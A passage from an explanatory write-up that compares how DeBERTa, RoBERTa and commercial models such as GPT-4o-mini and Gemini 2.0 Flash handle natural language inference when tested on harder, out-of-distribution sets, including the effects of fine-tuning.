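| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 86.9 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 65.9 |

The larger DeBERTa model scored 0.5 points higher than the smaller one on SNLI, but 3.2 points higher on the easier new sets and 6.4 points higher on the harder ones. This looks like a gain in effective robustness, unlike the average NLI result in Liu and colleagues' experiments with BERT. But a larger network does not always bring a gain of that size. RoBERTa Large averaged only about 0.6 points more than the smaller DeBERTa Base on both the easier and the harder sets.

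The commercial models' lead depends heavily on the test. On MultiNLI, the closest of these sets to an ordinary change of genre, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly below DeBERTa Large. Three of the six harder sets come from Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool pretrained transformers of the time, such as RoBERTa. GPT-4o-mini led DeBERTa Large by 15.9 points on those three sets and by 6.5 on the other three, so part of the older models' deficit comes from testing them on examples written to fool models like them.

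Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models differ from RoBERTa in more than size. They have had much more pretraining and development, and their training data may have included some of the test sets. The result is good evidence that newer models score higher on unfamiliar NLI data, but not that their parameter counts are the reason.

Fine-tuning also made these models less accurate on the harder sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 82.4 to 92.6 on SNLI but fell from 76.9 to 65.9 on the harder sets, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 64.8 to 59.6. On the easier sets, Gemini gained 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4. Choosing more difficult SNLI examples for fine-tuning recovered about 1.5 points for GPT-4o-mini on the harder sets. Replacing some of the SNLI examples with long, complex ones that the model had generated recovered 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, but both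 models remained well below their scores before fine-tuning.
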